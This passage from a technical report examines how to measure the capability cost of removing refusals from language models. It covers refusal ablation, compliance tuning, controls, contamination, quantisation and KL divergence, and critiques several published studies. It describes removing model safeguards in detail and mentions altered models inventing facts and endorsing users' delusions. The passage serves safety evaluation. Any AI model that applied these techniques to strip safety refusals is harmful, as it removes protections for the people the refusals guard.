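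Noise in a single run of the original model can also make many variants look better at once. In Abliterlitics' E4B comparison, 15 of the 23 variants beat the original on GSM8K, but all were compared with the same run of the original, and most of the gains are under two points. The project concludes that ablation can improve mathematics by shortening the model's thinking, but the highest-scoring variant wrote longer answers than the original, averaging 419 characters against 331. Running the original several times would show whether the gains are larger than the noise.

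### Compression and rounding

Many of the compressed copies mentioned earlier are quantised, meaning they store each weight with fewer bits. Kübler and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of two models scored 0.87 and 1.73 points below the originals, as much as many published losses from refusal removal. Most of the 8-bit versions lost very little. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B seemed to lose 39 points, but the loss was much smaller when the researchers ran the same file in a different program, so the cause was apparently a software fault.

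Quantising every model in the same way helps but may not cancel the effect. Many methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compared two 4-bit methods and drew that sample five times. In five of eight comparisons, changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher. An experimenter who can't run the models at full precision should therefore quantise the original, the altered model and the control with the same sample text, and repeat the comparison with other samples.

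Rounding can also erase a small alteration. Two of the Gemma 4 12B variants were fine-tuned models whose creator had added the weight changes to the original weights and saved the result in a 16-bit format. The changes were about a tenth of the smallest step the format could record, so most of the weights rounded back to their original values. Those files contained almost none of the alteration, so benchmarks on them would have shown almost no capability loss. Abliterlitics instead tested the two models with the changes stored separately at higher precision. Measuring residual refusal and capability on the same file guards against this mistake.

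### Benchmark questions in the training data

Contamination is the third reason a measured change may not be a change in ability. Compliance-tuning data may contain benchmark questions, particularly if it includes mathematics or science problems meant to protect general ability. A control run corrects for this only if its training data contains the same questions.

With access to the data, an experimenter can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark, then look for near matches with a few words or numbers changed. For a downloaded model, the data is usually unavailable. The alternative is to test every model on rewritten questions, for example GSM8K problems with new names and numbers and freshly calculated answers. Here is an invented result:

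| | Published questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 77 |
| Compliance-tuned | 82 | 74 |
| Control | 78 | 75 |
| A − C | +4 | −1 |

The original and the control each drop three points, which suggests that the rewritten questions are slightly harder. The compliance-tuned model drops eight. The extra five-point drop is probably due to remembered questions. On the rewritten questions, the model's apparent gain of four points becomes a loss of one.

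This check needs to include the other models, because rewording can make questions much harder, as it did when Nikolić and colleagues reworded school problems to feature unicorns and potions. A drop in one model's score therefore proves nothing by itself. Rewritten questions also help if the original model memorised part of the benchmark during pretraining. An alteration might disturb memorised answers more than skill, and the published questions would then exaggerate the loss.

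New questions written after the training data was collected are better still, but they are expensive to write, so such sets are usually small. With 200 questions and 10% flips, the standard error of A − C is 2.2 points, which is low enough to detect heavy contamination but too high to measure a small loss.

### Training that teaches the test format

Training data may teach a model a benchmark's answer format even if it contains none of the benchmark's questions. If the mathematics problems in a compliance run end with GSM8K's answer marker, the model will use that marker more reliably after training. This is a milder form of the practice effect described earlier, and comparing strict and flexible scores can reveal it. If the strict score rises by four points after training and the flexible score doesn't change, the model has learned to use the marker but hasn't improved at mathematics.

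For multiple-choice tests, the experimenter can search the training data for questions with lettered options, and test the models again with the options reordered or labeled with numbers. A gain in skill should remain after those changes. The simplest precaution is to put the same share of test-like examples into the control run, so that both models get the same practice.

### Prompts shared between the edit and the test

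Refusal ablation requires prompts to compute the refusal direction and choose the settings of the edit, though it needs no training answers. If some of the same prompts appear in the refusal test, the edit may work better on them than on new ones, making residual refusal look too low. Collections of harmful prompts often contain prompts taken from one another, so this overlap can occur even when the collections have different names.

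*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* checked its 972 harmful test prompts for contamination. It found that 36 exactly matched a prompt in the dataset used to build the edits and another eight matched approximately. If an edited model refused 40% of the other 928 prompts and none of these 44, its measured refusal rate would be 38.2%, less than two points too low. But the overlap was concentrated in two collections, and 17 of the matches were among the 100 prompts from JailbreakBench. In a study that used only those 100, the same assumptions would give a rate of 33.2%, almost seven points too low.

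Young reports the results with and without the 44 prompts. Leaving them out made two comparisons between older and newer models non-significant. Both had been borderline, with corrected p-values of 0.041 and 0.048, and removing any 44 prompts would weaken a test a little. The two comparisons may therefore have lost significance only because there was less data, rather than because of the overlap.

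These matches concern refusal, so they affect capability comparisons only when an experimenter uses residual refusal to decide which models to compare. Overlap among harmless prompts has a more direct effect, because it can make an edit's side effects look smaller. In the E4B comparison, Abliterlitics measured KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts. The ablation software in Young's study uses the same 100 prompts to search for edits with low divergence, so any variant made that way had an advantage, though variants made with older versions of the software may not have. For eight variants, their makers' published KL figures were 2.8 to 5.9 times higher than the new ones, which Abliterlitics attributes to a different set of prompts. A comparison of side effects therefore needs harmless prompts that nobody used to build or select any of the edits.

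## Finding out what a drop means

Even if the flips are lopsided, the marking is sound, and a control edit scores higher, a drop can still mean two things. The model may have lost knowledge or skill, or it may have kept its knowledge but become more likely to write something else, such as a popular myth, a guess, or whatever the user seems to want.

Whether a drop comes from a changed habit or lost knowledge matters most to a developer testing how dangerous a model could become. An attacker can often get around a changed habit with a better prompt or a few training examples, so a drop caused by one is weak evidence about the model's maximum capability. Lost knowledge is harder to restore. Someone who uses the altered model without further changes gets a wrong answer in either case, and may care less about the reason.

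### The drop on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the best test case because ablation lowered its score in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, by 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B) to 5.9 points (Yi 6B). The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with about half a point on MMLU.

They attribute this to many of the questions being close to ones a model would refuse. One, for example, asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence links UFOs to aliens. The ablated version called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as fear of panic. It presumably still had the original's knowledge about UFOs.

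Arditi and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers saw TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning away a model's safeguards. Ablation and fine-tuning change the weights in very different ways, so the shared result suggests that the drop is related to losing refusals. But comparing scores before and after each method doesn't replace a control.

A July 2026 analysis examined what the drop consists of by working through the possible explanations in turn. The author first ablated four models once each (a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B), choosing each direction with a screen for side effects like the one Arditi and colleagues used.

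### Ruling out the format and the wording

The first suspected cause was the multiple-choice format. In TruthfulQA's original version, a test-taker can often find the right option without reading the question. For example, one question is about what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. In two of the options you fall in, and in a third you drown. These more or less imply one another, and only one option can be right, so the answer is probably none of them, which makes "nothing happens" stand out. A test-taker using tricks like this can get about two-thirds of the questions right.

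The author therefore switched to a version that TruthfulQA's creators later recommended, which pairs the best true answer with the best false one. With two options there is no odd one out, but cues such as length remain, and the next step deals with those. Of the 817 questions, 790 had a usable pair.

A model "chooses" the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The truth margin measures how strongly it prefers the true one:

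margin = log-probability of the true answer − log-probability of the false answer,

with each log-probability averaged over the tokens of the answer. If the margin on a question falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the change Δ is −0.20. The model still chooses the true answer, but less firmly.

The second suspect was fluency. Myths tend to be crisp and familiar, like the one that swallowed gum takes seven years to digest, while the truth is often flat. An edit that merely made the model favour smooth phrases would lower its score. To test this, the author fitted a regression across the 790 questions:

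Δ = a + b₁ × fluency + b₂ × word frequency + b₃ × length.

Each predictor is the false answer's value minus the true answer's, with fluency measured by GPT-2, a much older language model. The intercept a is the expected change when the two answers match on all three. If wording explained the drop, a would be close to zero.

In Qwen, the average change was −0.113 and the intercept was −0.120. In Llama they were −0.082 and −0.083. Wording explained at most 3% of the variation between questions in any model. In Qwen, the fluency coefficient had the wrong sign for the theory, because the margin fell less where the false answer was more fluent than the true one.

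This makes fluency, at least as GPT-2 measures it, an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out familiarity. GPT-2's score reflects how natural a sentence is, not how often Qwen met a particular myth during pretraining. A slightly damaged model might favor the sayings it has seen most, in which case any edit of similar size could lower its score.

### Comparing a probe with the answers

The next experiment used a linear probe to look for the knowledge inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here on the model's activations as it reads statements, to tell true ones ("Lisbon is in Portugal") from false ones ("Lisbon is in Spain"). If an edit erased the knowledge, the probe should get worse. If the edit changed only which answers the model gives, the probe should do as well as before even though the answers get worse.

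In Qwen, the probe was right 87.3% of the time before ablation and 86.7% after it. The model chose the true answer on 49.9% of questions before ablation and 46.3% after, a significant drop by McNemar's test. Scores near 50% are normal on these questions. The author concludes that the model still represents the truth but has become more likely to state the popular falsehood.

The probe result supports that conclusion but can't establish it, because a probe can detect information in the activations that the model can't use. The same fact may be recorded along several directions at once. Ablation could destroy the copy that later layers rely on and leave others that a probe finds easily, especially if the experimenter retrains the probe on the edited model. Applying the original probe unchanged to the edited model is a stricter test, because it shows whether the information is still where it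 was.

A probe meant to measure knowledge can also end up detecting refusal. Kazei examined a probe trained to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, with refusals counted as wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of the questions in one set, so the probe could have scored well by detecting that the model was about to decline. To check, Kazei dropped the declined questions and trained a new probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, then trained another to detect declining. Both signals were present in this model, and the correctness signal was larger. Without that check, an experimenter could see the probe's accuracy fall after ablation and report lost knowledge when the edit had only removed the signal for declining.

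The most direct way to test whether the edited model's knowledge is still usable is to try to get the answers back. The experimenter can instruct the model to answer cautiously, show it some examples, or briefly fine-tune it on a few careful answers. The original model and the control need the same treatment, since it may help them too. If the gap between the edited model and the other two closes, the knowledge was usable and the edit had changed how the model tended to answer.

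The July data contain a small test of this kind. The author scored every model with and without six example questions and answers in the prompt. Qwen's score fell by 3.2 or 4.9 points without the examples and by 4.2 or 3.5 points with them, depending on whether the calculation adjusted for answer length. The examples raised both models' scores but did not close the gap between them. Six general examples are a mild intervention, so this hardly refutes the author's conclusion, but nobody has yet recovered the lost answers from this model.

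### What the models write when nobody offers options

People rarely ask a model to choose between two answers, so the author had the original and ablated versions of three models write their own answers to all 790 questions. The author recorded the predictions and the marking procedure beforehand. A judge model marked each answer without being told which version wrote it, and an answer counted as false only if a second, stronger judge also marked it false.

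| Model | True answer chosen, original | True answer chosen, ablated | Free answers with a falsehood, original | Free answers with a falsehood, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 49.9% | 46.3% | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% | 30.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 45.6% | 44.6% | not tested | not tested |

In Qwen, 115 answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way. Llama's rate of false answers rose about half as much, which was also significant, while Gemma's did not rise. The 1.5-point drop shown for Llama in the two-option test narrowly misses significance, but its drops under the other three versions of the scoring were significant. The models whose scores fell most in the two-option test also had the largest increases in false free answers, which makes it less likely that either result is due only to the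 test format.

Much of Qwen's increase came from invented details added to otherwise correct answers. For example, when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the ablated model confidently named one.

That example suggests a more specific explanation, that ablation makes the model less likely to say it doesn't know. As described earlier, the directions for safety refusals and for refusals based on missing knowledge are similar. Son and colleagues also found that what they learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals more readily than the reverse. An edit aimed at safety refusals could therefore also suppress "I don't know" answers.

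How much this matters would depend on how often the original model abstains. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, includes two of the same models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions for 38.80% of the questions, but Llama gave false ones for 30.00% and Gemma for 58.67%. Llama abstained on the remaining 31% or so, and Gemma on under 3%. If ablation turns abstentions into guesses, it could change many of Llama's answers but very few of Gemma's, which fits the pattern in the July results. Two models on a different benchmark can't confirm the idea, but an experimenter can easily test it by marking each free-form answer as correct, false or abstaining. If falsehoods rise by about as much as abstentions fall while correct answers stay level, the model has kept its knowledge and is guessing where it used to abstain.

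Longer answers are another possible cause. The judges checked whether each answer contained at least one falsehood, and an answer that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with four claims contains a falsehood 19% of the time and one with seven claims 30% of the time. That is almost exactly the rise in Qwen, even though each claim is as reliable as before. Measuring the share of claims that are false would separate the effect of longer answers from a drop in reliability.

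### What a control edit would add

The free-answer test used Gemma as the control, on the reasoning that if its falsehoods had risen too, ablation in general would have been the cause. The prediction that they would not rise held, and it carries more weight because it was made in advance. But Gemma is a different model and may tolerate editing better, so its result doesn't show how Qwen would respond to an edit of the same size that leaves refusals alone. The analysis reports no random-direction control to test this.

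An experimenter could get a comparison by making a dozen control edits to Qwen, of the kinds described earlier, and running all three measurements on each. If some of the controls raise falsehoods by nine or ten points, most of Qwen's twelve-point rise comes from disturbing the model at all. Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety, which allows a more specific test. If ablating the missing-knowledge direction alone produces the same invented details, lost caution is the likely cause.

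The analysis also made only one edit per model, and a different sample of prompts might have given a direction that did more or less harm. It covered four models that differ in family, size and training, so it can't show why two lost truthfulness and two did not. Both judges came from the same model family and may make the same errors, and their agreement with human labels was only moderate (a kappa of 0.61). Another group had found that a Gemma model was the worst affected, with a drop of 8.3 points on the older multiple-choice version, so the author regards the Gemma result as provisional. The analysis was a forum post, and the forum's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written or edited with a language model. Few people have therefore had a chance to check the measurements, though the rejection is not evidence against them.

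The author suggests that the models differ in how far their refusal directions overlap with the direction that separates true from false. Where they overlap, removing the refusal direction also removes part of the truth direction. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions in each model would test this with little computation. The probe's steady accuracy in Qwen counts somewhat against this explanation, because removing much of the truth direction should have made a probe that relies on it less accurate.

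### Why a low KL divergence is no certificate

The ablated Qwen model had a KL divergence of 0.034 from the original on ordinary prompts, low enough that most people in the field would accept the edit as clean. There are three ways a real change can still produce a figure this low.

A KL divergence check may leave out the prompts that matter. Arditi and colleagues required a divergence below 0.1, measured on 32 harmless instructions such as requests for a speech or a grammar exercise. None of these would reveal a change in how the model handles a conspiracy theory. Among their 13 models, the two with the highest divergence, 0.092 and 0.091, lost 1.4 and 2.4 points on TruthfulQA, while Yi 6B lost 5.9 points with a divergence of only 0.046.

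A small divergence can also be enough to change an answer. Imagine a question on which the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.55 and the false one 0.45, and an edit that swaps them. The model's preferred answer is now wrong, but the divergence is only

0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = 0.02.

An edit could flip every question of this kind and use up only a fifth of the permitted 0.1.

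Finally, the KL figure often covers only the first token of the reply. That is how the edit of Gemma-4-31B that lowered average capability by 21.4 points in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* stayed within the limit of 0.1. This edit was a version of edit C in the earlier table, corrected for the way the model rescales each layer's output. The model refused about half as many harmful requests after this edit as after edit C, and the first-token KL was slightly lower, at 0.061 against 0.069.

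The loss was very uneven. HumanEval fell by 53.0 points, from 92.7%, and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, fell by 33.6. IFEval fell by 10.4 points and MMLU-Pro by 9.7. Judging from the average, GSM8K hardly changed, so testing only school arithmetic would have missed the damage. An experimenter should read some of the failed programs before deciding what the model has lost, because a formatting fault could account for part of the drop in coding scores.

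### What full-answer divergence adds

Young also measured divergence over whole answers. The original model first answers 350 harmless prompts. The edited model then reads those answers, without writing any of its own, and the experimenter records the probability it assigns to each token. The divergence is the average, over all the tokens, of

log p(original) − log p(edited),

where each p is the probability that model gives to the token the original wrote. If the edited model would have written much the same answers, the result is close to zero.

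Full-answer divergence was 0.007 for edit C and 0.128 for the corrected version, about 18 times as much. This difference had not shown up in first-token KL. Across 56 edited models, the change in capability had almost no correlation with first-token KL (−0.03) but a moderate one with full-answer divergence (−0.48, where −1 would mean that more divergence always came with a worse change). All 56 had been selected to have a first-token KL of 0.1 or less, so the −0.03 shows only that first-token KL can't rank edits within that limit. A much larger first-token KL, such as 5, could still be harmful.

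The older data from Arditi and colleagues also support this. They calculated how much worse each ablated model was than the original at predicting the original's answers to 100 harmless instructions, which is effectively the same measure. The gap was largest for Yi 34B (0.068), Gemma 2B (0.057) and Qwen 7B (0.036). Yi 34B and Qwen 7B were also the only models with clearly lower scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, although their first-token KL was unremarkable.

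Even so, full-answer divergence is better for detecting possible damage than for measuring it. Edit D of Gemma-4-31B had a divergence of 0.279, more than twice that of the edit that ruined the model's coding, but lost only 2.2 points. Harmless changes in style can produce a large divergence, while a fatal error may barely raise the average. If an edit lowers the probability of one essential token in a 300-token program from 0.9 to 0.01, the program will almost certainly fail, but the token adds only ln(90) ÷ 300, or 0.015, to the average.

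Divergence is more informative when the experimenter measures it on text that uses the abilities in question, such as the original model's correct solutions to coding problems, and looks at the tokens where it is highest as well as the average. The experimenter should also measure it for control edits, to see how much divergence comes from editing this model at all.

### Choosing tests and stating the expected pattern

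Separating a changed habit from lost ability takes a well-chosen set of benchmarks, some close to refusal and others far from it. The close ones should include TruthfulQA and questions that have no answer, which show whether the model still admits ignorance. They should also include a test of agreeing with users, because helpful-only models tended to endorse users' delusions. In the cleanest version of that test, the model gets each question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and the score is how often the opinion changes the answer. The tests far from refusal should cover abilities such as arithmetic, coding and plain factual recall.

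Before running anything, the experimenter writes down the pattern that each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Tests near refusal | Tests far from refusal | After prompting or brief training to answer carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal changed the model's readiness to say things | Fall further than the control's | Stay level with the control's | Gap to the control mostly closes |
| Any edit of this size does damage | Fall about as far as the control's | Fall about as far as the control's | No gap to close |
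| Removal damaged abilities that refusing shares | Fall further than the control's | Fall further than the control's | Gap mostly remains |

The predictions should be numerical. For example, an experimenter who expects a changed habit might predict that the altered model will score at least three points below the control on TruthfulQA, but less than one point below it on arithmetic, coding and recall. The second prediction is a claim of equivalence, so testing it requires the larger samples described in the previous section.

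The two groups of tests should also be about equally sensitive to small changes in the model. Many models give nearly equal probability to both answers on TruthfulQA's two-option questions, so a small change can flip the answer. A strong model gets more than 95% of GSM8K questions right, usually by a wide margin. If the score falls on TruthfulQA but not on GSM8K, this difference in sensitivity might be the only reason. To guard against this, testers can include some far-off questions that the original model gets right about half the time, and compare changes in probability as well as in score.

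The far group needs several kinds of test because damage can be selective. In Gemma-4-31B, coding scores collapsed but arithmetic scores held steady. A result like that contradicts the changed-habit prediction, and the experimenter should report it as a failed prediction rather than reclassify coding as close to refusal afterwards.

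## How well published studies separate the two costs

Most published figures for the capability cost of removing refusals are total changes. How much of such a change could have a cause other than the loss of refusals depends on the design, and seven checks cover most of what matters:

- a comparable control, meaning an edit or run of similar size that leaves refusals in place
- matched data, which applies only to compliance tuning
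- several repeats, with new seeds or freshly sampled prompts
- a paired test, or at least an interval around each difference
- a count of truncated answers for every model
- a contamination check, covering benchmark questions in the training data and test prompts that helped to build the edit
- a refusal rate for every model, including the control

Without a control and refusal rates, nobody can attribute a capability loss to removing refusals, however precise the scores are. The other checks affect how much to trust the size of the measured loss.

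This report has not yet fully described five studies that compare capability before and after refusal removal. Arditi and colleagues, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* and the study of four reasoning models mentioned earlier all used ablation. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) also used it in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*. They removed refusals so that they could test whether a model can criticise and correct its own harmful answers. Wallace and colleagues used compliance tuning.

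| Study | Control | Matched data | Repeats | Test or interval | Truncated answers | Contamination | Refusal measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | None | Not applicable | One edit per model | Unpaired intervals | Not reported | Refusal prompts only | Yes |
| Chacón Menke and Tan | None | Not applicable | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Harmful answers, altered models only |
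| *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* | None | Not applicable | Single runs | Unpaired intervals | Not reported | Not reported | For one tool's edits only |
| Study of four reasoning models | None | Not applicable | One benchmarked edit per model | Unpaired standard errors | Harmful prompts only | Refusal prompts only | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues | None | No control run | Not reported | Unpaired intervals | Not reported | Mainly cybersecurity tests | Yes, with few figures |

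Five studies from earlier sections come closer to having a control, though each leaves a gap:

| Study | Closest thing to a control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 study of helpful-only models | Fine-tuning on the same amount of benign data | Tested behaviour rather than capability |
| Safety Tax | A second safety dataset with the same settings | No run on harmless data |
| Nikolić and colleagues | The model's accuracy before it learned to refuse | Taught refusals may be easier to remove |
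| *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* | One edit that happened to remove no refusals | The edit it labels a control also targets refusal |
| *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* | Ablation of a random direction | One random direction per model on MMLU |

### Small average losses and a few large ones

The oldest of these studies, by Arditi and colleagues, still covers the widest range of models. They ran six benchmarks on 13 chat models before and after ablation. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science questions), WinoGrande (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) and a reduced version of HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

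| Benchmark | Average change | Worst change | Best change | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 | 8 of 13 |
| Reduced HellaSwag | 0.0 | −2.5 | +3.2 | 7 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 | +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 | −1.0 | 13 of 13 |

Arditi and colleagues describe the changes outside TruthfulQA as mostly indistinguishable from noise. That is fair for any one model, but the noise shrinks in an average over 13. The changes on MMLU average −0.47 points with a standard error of 0.18, so ablation probably does lower MMLU scores, by somewhere between a tenth of a point and nine-tenths. (This treats the models as independent, although they come from only five families.)

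It is impossible to tell how much of that half point comes from removing refusals. Ablating a random direction in the same 13 models would have given a first answer. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of control elsewhere in the paper, when they studied how a specially optimised string of text gets round refusals. They compared it with random strings of the same length to rule out the effect of adding any string at all.

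The biggest exception in the table is Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, or about 83 fewer correct answers. Even without pairing the results by question, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a loss of 10.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the Qwen models with 1.8, 14 and 72 billion parameters changed by only −0.3, −1.0 and +0.8 points. The loss therefore seems specific to the 7B model or to the direction chosen for it. Recomputing the direction from a fresh sample of prompts would help show which.

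Following the practice of a public leaderboard at the time, Arditi and colleagues ran all of these benchmarks without the chat template, although they computed the refusal directions from prompts that used it. The scores may therefore not reflect how well the ablated models do arithmetic in an ordinary conversation.

Chacón Menke and Tan found a similar exception in a later Qwen model. They ablated four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran a set of benchmarks to check for side effects. These are some of the changes, in points:

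| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| Reduced GSM8K | −0.2 | −3.0 | +1.2 | −9.2 |
| Reduced TruthfulQA | −1.2 | −0.5 | −6.0 | −9.6 |
| Moral judgement, yes or no | −0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −20.0 |
| Physical health and safety, multiple choice | −4.1 | −1.2 | −10.2 | −6.9 |

The 9.2-point drop on GSM8K, from 83.7% to 74.5%, was measured on a reduced benchmark, which uses a small number of informative questions and a statistical model to estimate the score on the full test. Chacón Menke and Tan don't state how many questions theirs had. Such sets normally have 100, though Arditi and colleagues give 400 for their reduced HellaSwag. The unpaired interval runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of two with 100 questions, and from a loss of about 15 to a loss of four with 400. Estimating the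 full score adds further error, which averages about 2% according to a figure Arditi and colleagues cite.

Comparing the two models' answers question by question would help, but the paper gives only total scores. If the set had 100 questions and the ablated model got nine fewer right, the drop would be significant under McNemar's exact test only if 17 or fewer answers changed between right and wrong. So the result suggests that this model's arithmetic got worse, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much. The 3.6-point drop on the full MMLU is smaller but much better evidence of damage, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the margin of error is about one point.

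The largest drop in the table, Qwen2.5's fall from 73.7% to 53.7% on the moral judgement test, is the weakest evidence of lost ability. Chacón Menke and Tan read some of the answers and found that the ablated model almost always replied "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, the same as guessing, regardless of its ability. The ablated model could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test, although its scores there fell by up to eight points.

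Gemma's results are consistent with the edit changing its habits rather than its abilities. It lost 6.0 points on TruthfulQA and up to 10.2 on questions about safety, but only 1.1 on MMLU, and it gained slightly on arithmetic. Qwen2.5 fell on nearly everything, including tasks unrelated to refusal. Its refusals may depend on some of the same internal mechanisms as its other abilities, or this edit may have caused general damage to the model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a few random-direction edits of Qwen2.5.

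### Whether arithmetic is especially fragile

The principal finding of *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, an earlier study by Richard Young, is that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to ablation. Young tried four ablation tools on 16 models, but reports scores before and after ablation for only three models and three tools. One of the tools searches over many possible settings, while the other two apply an edit in a single pass. These are the changes on GSM8K:

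| Model | Search-based tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Seven of the nine changes are about 1.5 points or less, which is within the noise. GSM8K would also tend to show the widest range of changes even if ablation did nothing, because its standard error in this study is about three times that of MMLU or HellaSwag. The claim therefore depends on the search-based edits of Yi and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek result is borderline, with an unpaired interval from −8.2 to −0.7, and wouldn't be significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

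The drop in Yi's GSM8K score is certainly too large to be sampling noise, since the edited model got 248 fewer of the 1,319 questions right. Its MMLU and HellaSwag scores also fell by more than their noise, about 1.5 points each. But Young used strict marking on GSM8K, and only flexible marking of the same answers would show how much of the 18.81-point drop comes from worse arithmetic and how much from formatting.

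Young suggests that the circuits for refusing and for mathematics may overlap. If they do in Yi, any edit that removed the model's refusals should have hurt its arithmetic, but the other two edits, both single-pass, caused no measurable loss. Either those edits removed the refusals without damage, which would count against the overlap, or they left most of the refusals in place, in which case their steady scores are little evidence either way. Young reports refusal rates only for the search-based edits, so the study can't distinguish these two cases.

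A more ordinary explanation, which Young mentions when introducing the benchmark, is that a word problem takes several exact steps, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. If an edit added a 1% chance of error to each of 20 steps, about 18% of the solutions that used to be correct would fail, because 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. A test that needs only one step would lose about 1%. Arithmetic is therefore sensitive to any disturbance, whatever its target, so a generic change would also cause a large loss on GSM8K.

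Arditi and colleagues' results don't support a general weakness in arithmetic either. Their median change on GSM8K was −0.4 points, about the same as the average change on MMLU. Across the studies, an occasional model or edit loses a lot while most lose very little, and an average hides this. For example, the search-based tool's mean loss of 7.81 points on GSM8K is larger than two of the three losses it averages.

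KL divergence would not have identified the bad cases. Young describes values below 0.1 as excellent preservation, but DeepSeek, at 0.043, lost 4.47 points on GSM8K, while Mistral, at 0.317, lost only 0.15. A high divergence may also depend on the edit rather than the model. The search-based edit of Qwen2.5 7B had a divergence of 1.646, whereas all the selected edits of that model in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* stayed at or below 0.1.

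Two edited versions of a fourth model, Zephyr 7B, scored 33.36% and 33.21% on GSM8K. Young takes the agreement as a sign that the edits preserved the model's abilities, but there is no score for the original, so both versions could have lost ten points.

### Losses in long reasoning

The study of four reasoning models reports more consistent losses. Its researchers tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its written reasoning. The tests were the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond, and BBEH Mini, a reduced set of especially hard reasoning problems. The ablated model scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original's score.

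If ablation had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 12 results come from only four edits, so they aren't independent, but some real loss is likely. Individual results are much less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, a comparison between two models that both solve half of them has a margin of error of about 25 points. For GPQA Diamond the margin is about ten points. A 10% relative loss from a score of 50% is five points, which is smaller than either margin.

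The researchers proposed that refusal is entangled with general ability, but the study can't test this because they made no control edit. Three other explanations remain possible.

Ablation kept some of the reasoning from finishing. On a set of harmful prompts, the share of unfinished answers rose in all four models after the kind of edit used for the benchmarks, for example from 0.5% to 2.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 2.4% to 4.1% in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers saw some endless loops and gibberish. Increases of this size couldn't account for a 30% loss, but they could account for some of the smaller losses, and a model has more chances to get stuck on a hard competition problem than on a harmful request. The paper doesn't report how many benchmark answers were unfinished.

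The reasoning study also screened for side effects less thoroughly than Arditi and colleagues did. It used the layer that worked best against refusals while leaving the model's answers mostly coherent and complete. A direction chosen this way may do damage that a more careful choice would avoid.

Finally, the direction may contain more than refusal. For the benchmarked edits, the researchers averaged activations over the whole written reasoning, then subtracted the average for traces that led to compliance from the average for traces that led to refusal. The refusal traces contain reasoning about rules and consequences, while the compliance traces contain planning for an answer. Removing the difference could therefore disturb how the model reasons, even if refusal and reasoning are separate in the model.

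The researchers ran the benchmarks only on the reasoning-based edits. A better test would also use the second direction they computed for each model, from the few tokens between the prompt and the start of the reasoning. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, yet ablating either one sharply reduced refusals. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the refusal rate fell from 60.0% to 7.5% with one and 8.5% with the other. If ablating the second direction removes refusals just as well without lowering the benchmark scores, the loss comes from the choice of direction.

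*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* also tested Qwen3-8B and found that neither refusal ablation nor random ablation lowered its MMLU score. This is compatible with the losses that seem to occur on long tests, since the MMLU test left no room for written working. Ablation may impair recall little but long reasoning more. To check that, an experimenter would need to run random ablation on the long tests as well.

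### Compliance tuning without a control run

The gpt-oss study covers capability only briefly, but it matters because its results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even the maliciously fine-tuned versions of the larger model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

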